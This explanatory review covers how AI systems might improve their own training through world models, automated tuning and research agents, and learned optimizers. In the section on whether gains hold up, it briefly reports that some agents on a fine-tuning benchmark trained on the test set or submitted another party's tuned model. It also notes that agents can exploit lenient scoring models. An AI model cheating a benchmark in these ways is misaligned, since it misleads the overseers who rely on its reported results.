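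A policy can still become better than the behavior in the recordings by combining parts of different recordings or dropping their mistakes. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) tested this on 26 Atari games. An expert policy supplied about two hours of recorded play per game, and new policies then trained entirely inside world models of the games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the new policies had a median score of 0.77. They beat the expert in a few games, including Amidar and Seaquest.

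The saving is smaller than it looks, because the expert had learned from hundreds of millions of steps in the real games. Its skill was needed because random play never reaches the later stages of some games. But according to Kim, a model trained only on an expert's narrow path typically fails as soon as the new policy strays from it. The expert therefore began with random actions and gradually made fewer of them.

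Collecting new experience with the improved policy could make the process recursive. A better policy reaches new parts of the environment, the experience it collects there improves the world model, and the better world model may then train the next policy more effectively. Dreamer 4 can't do this as it stands, because its policy's actions don't change the world model. Dreamer 3 does repeat the whole cycle, but its published results compare entire training runs, so they don't show whether later world models were better than earlier ones for training policies.

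A swap test could settle this by training copies of one policy in an earlier and a later world model. Kim ran a similar comparison with world models of different sizes. In three of four games, the model that predicted held-out recordings more accurately also produced a clearly better policy, and in the fourth there was little difference. A better world model can therefore improve a policy more, although here Kim made the model better by choosing its size.

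## Do skills learned in generated worlds carry over to other environments?

Dreamer 4 learned to simulate one game. Other world models can generate many environments from short descriptions, so an agent could practise in far more places than anyone has recorded or programmed. If its scores rise there, it may have learned something general, such as how to walk around obstacles, or it may have learned only the quirks of the model that generates the scenes. One way to find out is to test the agent in an environment that the model didn't generate.

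### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a person or an agent can move through. It generates 24 frames per second from the prompt, the earlier frames and the user's actions (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, no game engine runs in the background. If the user bumps into a ball, the model itself predicts how the ball rolls.

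Genie 3 doesn't store a three-dimensional map either. Once a house is out of view, the model can redraw it only from earlier frames. One minute of play adds 1,440 frames, and the model has about 42 milliseconds to produce each one. Its visual memory reaches back about a minute, and its scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes. In January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) introduced a public prototype that limited each scene to 60 seconds.

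Agents can do little in these scenes except move around. A text command can change the weather or add a character, but the agent doesn't necessarily make these changes itself. Genie 3 also has difficulty simulating interactions among independent characters.

In October 2026, DeepMind announced a successor, Genie 4, which adds sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement, according to Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*. A model from Gemini, Google's general-purpose family, now helps to steer the simulation by planning sequences of events, while Genie 4 generates the images and sound. If a stove catches fire in a generated kitchen, for example, smoke should appear, the sprinklers should start and people should react. Scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice the prototype's limit, according to a Chinese news report that cites The Verge, 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？*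 (2026). Google opened Genie 4 to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in November, according to Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*.

A video can be smooth even if the world it depicts is inconsistent, a distinction central to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, gives the example of a visitor who walks around a castle and comes back to find an extra tower, even though each frame may have followed naturally from the one before. Google acknowledges that objects and details in Genie 4 can drift in this way. This can be worse than a visual flaw for an agent training in such a world, because if tools often vanish from where the agent left them, it gains little from remembering where they were.

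### SIMA 2's training loop

SIMA 2 is a DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional games using only the images on the screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) describes fine-tuning a small Gemini model, mostly on recordings of people playing games, then training it with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Without this training, the small model completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

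SIMA 2 can then learn a new game without human demonstrations, in a loop of four steps.

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from the current situation.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
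4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the updated agent makes the next ones.

The team chose the scoring instructions by comparing the resulting scores with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The task setter can also use the agent's results to target its weaknesses.

The team tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. In the first experiment, people supplied a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, opening a menu and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it succeeded on all of them and scored higher on average than people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

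In the second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks. SIMA 2 had trouble with ASKA's crafting menu at first, so the task setter focused on the menu until the agent learned to use it. People then told the trained agent what to do at each stage of the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The third experiment used worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, where one task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and was tested in natural scenes, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

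### How strong is the SIMA 2 evidence?

The Gemini model that scored the agent's practice also scored the fixed tasks in ASKA and the tests in Genie 3. If the model gives credit for standing near a campfire when the task is to put it out, the agent can learn to stand there and still pass the test. The comparison with human preferences makes such errors less likely, but it covered only a few recordings. The shelter is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's score, but it is a single demonstration in which people chose the agent's goals.

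SIMA 2 was tested on the same fixed tasks it had practiced, so the result shows that it can learn tasks in an unfamiliar game from its own attempts, but not that it can apply those skills elsewhere. ASKA is also an ordinary game, not a generated world.

The Genie 3 experiment tested the agent on scenes it hadn't practised in. But the same world model generated the urban and the natural scenes, so they could share errors, such as an unrealistic response to a key press. The tasks mainly involved navigation, the easiest skill to practise in Genie 3. The experiment is evidence that skills transfer from one kind of generated scenery to another, but it doesn't show that practice in Genie 3 helps in a game or on a robot.

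There is some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from other environments to generated worlds. When SIMA 2 had learned to act only in games and research environments, it could already find its way to places in Genie 3's photorealistic worlds.

Learning to play games also made the model somewhat worse at other tasks. Compared with the Gemini model it was based on, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on AIME mathematics problems and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest. They came from the initial training on games, before the self-improvement loop, but they show that a rising game score doesn't necessarily mean the model is improving in general.

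The experience that SIMA 2 collects can help train its next version. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) calls this a "virtuous cycle". The agent is therefore part of its own improver, much like a language model that trains on its own checked solutions. The other parts of the improver (the task setter, the scoring model and Genie 3) stay the same, although the task setter can react to the agent's results. A swap test between an early and a late version of SIMA 2 could show whether a better agent also collects better training data.

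### Robots that practise in predicted video

For a robot, the other environment is the physical world. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers have used world models with these policies. At first, they mostly used a world model to check or rank actions a policy proposed. Later they used it as an environment in which the policy could practise, and some recent systems update the world model and the policy together.

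Even realistic video is useful for training a robot policy only if it changes in the right way when the robot's action changes. Suppose a model trained on many recordings of a gripper picking up a cup shows the cup rising whether or not the gripper closes. The video may look perfect, but a policy trained on it can't learn that it needs to close the gripper.

WMPO, which is typical of current work, first trains a video model to predict the next frame in recorded demonstrations. It then trains a policy in the predicted video with GRPO, using a vision-language model to score the results. World-Gymnast, a 2026 system, trains policies in a similar way but also tests them on a physical robot. This is a much stricter test than another generated scene, because the policy can no longer benefit from errors in the video model.

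Demonstrations alone are poor training data for a world model because they mostly show successes. A model trained on few examples of a cup slipping may predict that almost any grasp will work. VLAW, like World-VLA-Loop, therefore also trains the world model on the policy's own attempts, including the failures. The environment in which the policy practises can then improve along with the policy, unlike in SIMA 2's loop, but the robot still has to make some real attempts.

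### Training a world model for the policy's benefit

A more accurate video model isn't always a better place to practise. In an image of 10,000 pixels, 100 might show a gripper and a cup. Suppose one model has an average squared error of 0.001 on the background and 0.2 on the gripper and cup, while another has errors of 0.004 and 0.01. The first model has the lower average error over the whole image, about 0.0030 compared with 0.0041, but the second is far more accurate about whether the robot is holding the cup.

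Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, therefore train the world model according to how much it helps the policy. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ those of the world model. One round of imagined practice gives an updated policy

θ⁺(φ) = θ + η∇J_model(θ; φ)

where J_model is the return that the world model predicts and η is the learning rate. The plus sign appears because the policy is maximizing a return instead of minimizing a loss. DRILL then adjusts φ to increase

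J_target(θ⁺(φ))

which is the updated policy's return in the environment where it will actually have to work. The world model can't raise this number by predicting success too often, because its own predictions don't determine the final score.

The full version of DRILL calculates how a small change in φ would alter the policy update, and how that would alter the return. Each adjustment to the world model requires 30 attempts in the target environment. A less demanding version needs none. It still trains the world model on prediction errors, but gives more weight to situations the policy often reaches and to actions that turn out much better or worse than average. The weights are negative for worse-than-average actions, so the model may become less accurate about them.

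The team tested both versions on object-handling tasks in five robot simulators. The table shows averages across the five simulators for a policy with 3 billion parameters. RLVR-World is an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to make a world model's predictions more accurate.

| Training method | Success rate in percent | Pixel error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in the target simulator only | 25.5 | Not applicable |
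| WMPO | 59.4 | 8.4 |
| VLAW | 61.0 | 8.7 |
| RLVR-World | 64.7 | 7.2 |
| DRILL, cheaper version | 69.6 | 9.3 |
| DRILL, full version | 72.5 | 9.8 |
| DRILL, full version, starting from RLVR-World's model | 75.5 | 8.6 |

The full version of DRILL beat WMPO by 13.1 points, although its pixel error was 17% higher. Accuracy still matters, since RLVR-World had the lowest pixel error and also beat WMPO, and the combination of RLVR-World and DRILL performed best. The policy in the first row used as many episodes in the target simulator as the full version of DRILL but had no imagined practice. The large difference between these two suggests that a world model can help a policy learn much more from a small amount of experience in the target environment.

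VLAW scored only 1.6 points higher than WMPO. This is weak evidence against updating the policy and world model together, because Kang, Luo and colleagues tested VLAW only in simulators and as a baseline for their own method.

Success rates still fell when imagined rollouts became too long. On one set of long tasks, WMPO's success rate fell from 67.4% to 49.8% as the team lengthened the rollouts from 20 steps to 200. The full version of DRILL peaked at 83.4% with 100 steps and fell to 78.6% with 200. Both declines fit the error bound in the previous section.

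The world model also has to keep training as the policy changes. When the team froze the weights early in training in the version that uses less compute, average success on three simulators fell from 69.2% to 64.9%.

DRILL's policies handled changes to the test scenes better than the others did. Their success rate fell by 18.6% of its original value, compared with 30.2% for WMPO. But all of these tests took place in simulators, and the full version of DRILL had received feedback from the same simulators during training. Kang, Luo and colleagues note that real cameras, delayed movements and safety limits could affect the method. The 30 attempts per adjustment would also be slow and expensive on a physical robot.

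DRILL is one of the few methods that change part of the improver to make it a better improver. However, the rule for making those changes stays fixed. Each row of the table also comes from a complete training run rather than a test that swaps an early world model for a late one.

### Simulated websites and rare traffic

A world model can generate text instead of images. An agent that uses websites or software tools mostly receives text, so a language model can replace the environment. The model reads the task, the previous steps and the agent's latest action, then writes what the website or tool would return. The agent can practice this way without sending a real email or buying anything by mistake, and without a real website having to be reset after every attempt.

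DreamGym, a system from 2025, trains agents in this way. Its language model reasons about the effect of each action before writing the next state and the reward, and it can refer to stored examples of real interactions. It also creates new tasks that challenge the current agent. DreamGym's developers reported that agents trained only on simulated interactions could match agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in the real environments. Further training there improved these agents again, so a developer can do most of the early training cheaply in simulation.

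The main danger is that a simulation will accept actions the real environment would reject. Suppose an agent submits a flight booking without a date. A real website would reject it, but a language model simulating the website might write a confirmation page because bookings usually end with one. The agent would then learn to leave out the date. SPADE's environments avoid this problem because they are programs, which apply the same rules every time. But someone has to write those rules, which is hard for a large website that changes often.

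Simulators are useful in driving because they can produce dangerous events safely. The self-driving car company Waymo adapted Genie 3 for this purpose in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (AI model)*. The resulting Waymo World Model generates matching camera images and lidar readings, which measure distances with laser light. It can create situations that real cars rarely encounter. Genie 3's general training may help it depict events missing from Waymo's own recordings. But the rarer an event is, the fewer recordings there are to check whether the simulated version is realistic, and a car trained on an unrealistic version could learn the wrong response.

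## How much of the tuning of a training run can be automated?

Before a training run starts, someone has to choose its hyperparameters. One is the learning rate, which usually follows a schedule that raises it early and lowers it toward the end. Another is the batch size, the amount of text used for each update. Other settings determine the architecture, such as the number of layers, and the data mixture, which is the share of text from each source. All these choices are part of the improver.

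The main obstacle to automating tuning is the amount of computation it requires. Trying three values for each of 14 settings in every combination would take 3¹⁴ runs, or about 4.8 million. At five minutes each, they would take 45 years on one GPU. Training a large model can take weeks on thousands of GPUs, so developers can't repeat the run many times. They have to try only a few combinations, adjust settings during training, or search on a small model and apply the results to the large one.

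### Search by trial

Random search chooses the value of every setting at random in each trial. The chance that at least one of k trials lands among the best 5% of combinations is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is about 95% for 60 trials, regardless of the number of settings. But if only one combination in 10,000 is very good, 60 trials probably won't find one.

Bayesian optimization uses the results of past trials to choose the next one. One common version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), divides past trials into a good group and the rest, then looks for settings that are common in the good group and rare in the rest. If 60% of the good trials used a learning rate near 0.04, compared with 20% of the others, such rates are three times as common in the good group, and TPE will try more values near 0.04.

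Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, changes settings during the run. Several copies of a model train in parallel. The method periodically replaces a weak copy's parameters and settings with those of a stronger one, then changes the settings at random.

For example, take a model with one parameter whose gradient is the distance from the best value plus random noise with variance 1. One step with learning rate η turns an expected squared error e into

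(1 − η)²e + η²

A high learning rate removes a large error quickly but adds more noise. Suppose three copies start with an error of 100 and train for three rounds of five steps. After each round, the worst copy takes the best copy's parameter and, in this example, half that copy's learning rate.

| Copy | Round 1: rate, final error | Round 2: rate, final error | Round 3: rate, final error |
|---|---|---|---|
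| A | 0.4, 0.85 | 0.4, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.25 |
| B | 0.2, 10.8 | 0.2, 1.26 | 0.1, 0.10 |
| C | 0.1, 34.9 | 0.2, 0.19 | 0.2, 0.12 |

C copies A after the first round, and B copies C after the second. The winning parameter has therefore trained at rates of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a falling schedule that nobody set in advance. Its error is 0.10, compared with 0.16 after 15 steps at the best constant rate.

The search required three runs instead of one, which is too many for a model whose training already fills a data center. It can also drop settings that perform poorly at first but would give better results later.

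### Gradients for the settings

For a continuous setting such as the learning rate, a gradient can show which way to move. Let g be the gradient before a step and g′ the gradient after it. The loss after the step changes with the learning rate at a rate of

−g′ · g

If g and g′ point the same way, the step was too short and η should rise. If they point in opposite directions, the step overshot.

In the one-parameter example from the first section, a learning rate η of 0.05 moved θ from 1 to 1.8. The gradient was −16 before the step and −9.6 after it, so the derivative of the loss after the step with respect to η is −153.6. Subtracting 0.0001 times this derivative raises η to about 0.065. The ideal value for that step was 0.125, so the change is in the right direction.

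The factor of 0.0001 is a new hyperparameter. In *Gradient Descent: The Ultimate Optimizer* (2022), Chandra and colleagues had a second optimizer tune the first, a third tune the second, and so on. Taller stacks of optimizers were less sensitive to the initial values people chose. Each level still uses an ordinary hand-designed optimizer, not a trained model.

A tuning method that looks only one step ahead tends to choose learning rates that are too low, because a low rate reduces noise immediately while the lost progress shows up later. Taking the gradient through a whole run avoids this, but it requires storing or recomputing every step, and over thousands of steps the gradient can become enormous or vanish. Whole-number choices, such as the number of layers, have no gradient.

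### From small models to large ones

Developers therefore do most of their tuning on small models. The simplest approach is to copy the best settings to the large model, but this can fail because a learning rate that suits a small model may be too high for a wider one. In a layer with n inputs, each about 1 in size, Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If the changes line up with the inputs, each output moves by about nη. A learning rate tuned at a width of 256 would then move the output 16 times as far at a width of 4,096. Making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width keeps the movement the same.

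Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out such rules for every layer in a method called μP. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion parameters, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a public program for training small language models, has similar rules built in. The user chooses the depth (the number of layers), and the program calculates the width, learning rates and training length. Karpathy accepts a change only if it works at every depth.

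The rules don't cover everything. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy had tuned the batch size to half a million tokens on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. Short runs can favor a smaller batch. In 83 automated experiments that Garry's List describes, an AI agent halved the batch size, which allowed more updates in the time available. Each choice may have been right for its setting. Training length matters too, since Bjorck and colleagues found in 2024 that the best learning rate falls as a model trains on more text.

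An optimizer's speed advantage can also shrink as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned several optimizers at each model size. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

Some methods help more as scale increases. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) cites research by Gundlach and colleagues in which the largest efficiency gains came from these methods. A search on small models could discard such a method because it doesn't help much at that scale.

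### Karpathy's autoresearch

The methods above need a person to list the settings and their ranges. A language-model agent can edit the training program itself, so it can also add a new kind of layer or fix a bug. In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the file that contains the model, optimizer and training procedure. After each edit, the program trains a small model for five minutes. The edit is kept if the loss on validation text (text held out of training) falls, and undone otherwise.

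Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made training a larger model 11% faster. According to Karpathy's log on the nanochat leaderboard, the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and its changes cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by 10.9%. The comparison with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses an average over 22 benchmarks.

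Some of the 20 changes may have been luck. By the first section's calculation, about six of 700 useless changes would be accepted by chance if the errors are independent. But luck on the small model can't explain a gain in new runs of a larger one. The test is also noisy. Before the changes, three of Karpathy's seven runs of the same training command scored below GPT-2's 0.2565. With the changes, five runs averaged 0.269, although they trained on less text.

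People's choice of data had helped more. A few days earlier, switching to a different public dataset had accounted for most of a 27% drop, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents which only adjust numbers in a fixed architecture "offer little beyond classical HPO [hyperparameter optimization] tools". Most of the accepted changes that Garry's List shows from the 83-experiment series are of this kind, including new learning rates and a shorter attention window. In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another public project. It then wrote some new architectural components that helped, and the time fell further, to 1.65 hours.

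### Agents and ordinary search at equal compute

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with older methods on the autoresearch task. Each method ran three times, each with a different random seed and 24 hours of GPU training time. The older methods could change 14 settings within ranges that people had chosen. The table shows the validation loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The starting program scored about 0.991.

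| Method | What it could change | Average best loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

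The Qwen agent did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 settings, because it kept making small changes near the starting point. With Opus and access to the code, the agent was as good as TPE. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent still falls short, but a difference of 0.0002 means little with three seeds. The time limit also favored the agents, because it excluded the language models' own computation.

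Centaur combines a language model with CMA-ES, an older method that keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the settings and shifts it toward those that score well. In 30% of trials, the language model receives the distribution and can replace the settings CMA-ES proposes. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and the model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also chose an attention pattern that needs less compute. When a 27-billion-parameter model made 80% of the choices, the result was worse than with CMA-ES alone.

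TPE did much worse in a broader test. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave each method up to 100 experiments for each of nine goals, such as reaching a given quality with fewer parameters or in less time. TPE ranked last overall, behind six agent systems running Claude Opus 5. It cut the time needed to reach the required quality from 600 seconds to 510, while a simple agent that tried one change at a time cut it to 210.

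The main reason is probably that TPE could choose only from a fixed list of settings. An agent trying to reduce the number of parameters reused the same weights in several layers, which was not on the list. The result therefore shows how much a fixed list can leave out when the goal requires a different design, not that agents are better at choosing numbers.

### Searching over larger parts of the recipe

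AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has shortened the training of a frontier model. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so that code had probably taken up only about 5% of the training time.

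This kind of search avoids much of the problem of scale. Engineers can time a matrix multiplication at its real size in a fraction of a second, without training a model, and can check that the answer is still right. They can't test a new learning-rate schedule this way, because its effect on quality appears only after training.

Yang's thesis argues that AI can search more training algorithms than people could explore by hand. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues had a language model propose ideas, which an automated system coded and ran, and used the results to guide the next proposals. Within ten rounds, the search cut a small pretraining run from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. On a post-training task, it found a method that reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. But most models ran out of useful ideas early. When the team trained a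 model to propose better ideas, the average idea improved but the best ones didn't, because the model settled on simple changes.

### Do the gains hold up?

A search that tests hundreds of changes against one validation score can keep changes that raised the score only by chance. The risk is greater if the agent can access the test set. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, some agents on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents fine-tune a model, trained on the test set or submitted a model that someone else had already tuned.

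Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes stricter checks. The company gave 18 models a program that trains a 124-million-parameter language model and asked them to reach a fixed validation loss in fewer steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times with seeds it couldn't change. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. These checks guard against lucky seeds, but not against changes that help only with this model and dataset.

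The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the best human version needed 2,600. Without internet access, Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. The models mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published ones, but the better models tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

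Access to other people's ideas can make a large difference. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an experiment from May on the same task, agents could read public submissions. The two agents together made about 10,000 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990. When the team required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress, but sometimes to restart an agent or enforce the rules.

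There is some evidence that improvements found on small models carry over to larger ones. METR traces the Muon optimizer to a related contest, in which people and AI agents compete to train a model of a fixed size in the least time. A person introduced Muon there, and developers later used it in the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. By March 2026, the contest's 77 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. AI agents were credited in four of them, and METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate. But one agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

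Agents' own discoveries have so far been tested only on small increases in scale. Autoresearch's changes carried over to a model with twice as many layers. Chen and colleagues combined discoveries from their ten-minute searches and trained the resulting model for an hour. Its loss on held-out text was 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the original program. The gains survived longer training, but the model was no larger.

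The August experiment also comes close to a swap test, because every model started from the same program on the same hardware. With the same agent software and about three days each, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 3,018 steps and its successor, Opus 5, reached 2,920. The newer model seems to be better at improving a training recipe, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, because two runs of one model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day and the published figures are each model's best run. The recipe trains a model with 124 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the same changes would help train the next Opus.

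## Can an optimizer be learned, and can it train its own successor?

The methods in the previous section mostly tune training runs that use a hand-designed optimizer such as AdamW. A learned optimizer replaces the update rule with a small trained model. In principle, it can train any neural network, including its own successor, which would be an unusually literal form of recursive self-improvement.

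### Adam's rule and a learned one

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter θ. If g is the current gradient, one step is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm/√v

apart from small corrections that matter mainly at the start of a run. The momentum m averages recent gradients, and v averages their squares. If the gradient hardly changes from step to step, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, and the parameter moves by about the learning rate η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter barely moves.

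A learned optimizer keeps similar averages but replaces the last line with

θ ← θ − λ₁d · exp(λ₂s), where (d, s) = f(features; φ)

Here f is a small neural network with parameters φ. Its output d gives the direction of the change and s adjusts the size, while λ₁ and λ₂ are small constants. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) starts from a design in which f has fewer than 200 parameters and receives 39 features for each parameter it updates.

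*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) lists the features that a learned rule takes as input. They include the gradient, the parameter's current value, the number of steps so far, and averages of squared gradients over each row and column of a weight matrix. The rule also receives three momentum averages, with β set to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and momentum divided by √v, which is nearly Adam's step. It can therefore imitate Adam closely and depart from it where that helps.

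The optimizer applies the same learned rule, f, to each parameter separately, so f can be fitted on tiny networks and then run on a large one, though it may not work well there.

### How meta-training works

Finding good values for φ takes a second training process around the first.

1. Pick a task, such as training a small image classifier from random starting parameters.
2. Train the classifier with the current rule for N steps. This is the inner loop.
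3. Compute the meta-loss, usually the average loss over the run or the loss at the end.
4. Estimate how a small change to φ would have changed the meta-loss, and adjust φ accordingly. This is the outer loop, and a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam normally runs it.

The estimate in step 4 is the difficult part. As with hyperparameters, a gradient taken through a whole run can become enormous or vanish, because it multiplies together one factor per step. A small disturbance that grew by 1% at each step would be about 440 million times larger after 2,000 steps, and one that shrank by 1% at each step would almost disappear. Gradients calculated this way are often too noisy to use.

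Most recent work avoids backpropagating through the run by using evolution strategies. The outer loop draws a random change ε, tries both φ + ε and φ − ε, and averages

(L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)) ε / (2σ²)

over many draws, where L is the meta-loss and σ is the standard deviation of the entries of ε. This also smooths out sharp irregularities in the meta-loss. But every draw requires two inner training runs. With 1,000 draws and runs of 2,000 steps, a single update of φ takes 4 million inner steps.

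Shorter inner runs take less compute but introduce a bias, because a rule that looks best after 50 steps may be poor after 5,000. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, reduced this problem with persistent evolution strategies. The method divides a long run into segments and updates φ after each one. It carries the half-trained network and the accumulated random changes into the next segment, so that later losses are still used to evaluate earlier changes. This removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier.

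The meta-loss also determines what a learned optimizer gets better at. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer fitted to reduce the loss on training data did so faster than existing methods, but the networks it trained performed poorly on test data.

### From 2016 to VeLO

Marcin Andrychowicz and others published an influential early learned optimizer in 2016. It was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and it reached a lower loss than Adam on small problems. In meta-training, they accounted for each update's effects over at most the next 20 steps.

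By 2020, Metz and colleagues could start with inner runs of 240 to 360 steps and had built about 6,000 training tasks. Optimizers trained on more tasks did better on new ones. The resulting optimizer also favored small parameters, although nobody had programmed it to. The team tested it on the function ½(x − y)², for which every point with x = y is equally good. Adam went to the nearest such point, while the learned optimizer drifted toward x = y = 0, as if the function contained a penalty on large parameters. This may be because the meta-loss used validation data, and small parameters often help a network generalize.

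*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) is a learned optimizer trained at a much larger scale. For each weight matrix, a recurrent network with 512 units takes in the matrix's summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and generates the weights of a tiny network that updates the matrix's individual parameters. Meta-training took about four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil and colleagues estimate this at about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

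VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 fairly small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half. On over 85% of the tasks, one VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam, with different settings. VeLO learned its own step-size schedule, which starts with small steps, moves to larger ones and shrinks them toward the end.

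The advantage disappeared on tasks unlike those used in meta-training. VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters, and on an 8-billion-parameter language model it was unstable and did worse than an untuned baseline. Very few meta-training tasks had used models with even 25 million parameters. VeLO also got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, the maximum length used in meta-training, and it had trouble continuing from a partly trained network because every meta-training run had started from random parameters.

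*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) then tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five ordinary optimizers with default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task. It also still has a setting, the length of the run, which the user has to specify in advance. When the team specified 75% of the allowed time instead of 100%, VeLO reached the target training loss on one task where it had previously failed, but missed it on another where it had previously succeeded. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the original results looked better because most of the test tasks resembled the meta-training tasks and the comparison on larger tasks included only Adam.

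### When meta-training pays

Meta-training is an investment that later training runs have to repay. If it costs C and then saves an amount S on each of n runs, it pays when

C < nS

Suppose a run would cost R with the old optimizer. If the learned one needs a fraction q of the steps, and each step takes h times as long, then

S = R(1 − qh)

Only new tasks count toward n, as Rezk and colleagues point out, because meta-training has already found good solutions to the old ones.

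For VeLO, C is 4,000 TPU-months. If it halved the compute needed for runs that would otherwise take one TPU-month each, it would break even after 8,000 runs. For runs of 1,000 TPU-months, it would break even after eight. These larger runs offer the biggest possible savings, but they usually train large models, which VeLO's meta-training had not prepared it for and on which it didn't work well.

Making the learned rule work on larger models would improve the balance, and so would reducing the compute that meta-training takes. Recent projects have tried to do both.

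### Celo2: learning less

Celo2 reduced meta-training to 4.5 GPU-hours by having people specify more of the optimizer. Its network f has two hidden layers of eight units and outputs only the direction of each update. The user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam.

Celo2 then processes the direction in two fixed steps. The first is orthogonalization, which is borrowed from the hand-designed optimizer Muon. It makes the matrix of changes to a weight matrix about equally strong in all directions, so that a few patterns don't dominate. The second step rescales the result to a standard size. In the full version, AdamW handles the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and other parameters that don't form ordinary weight matrices.

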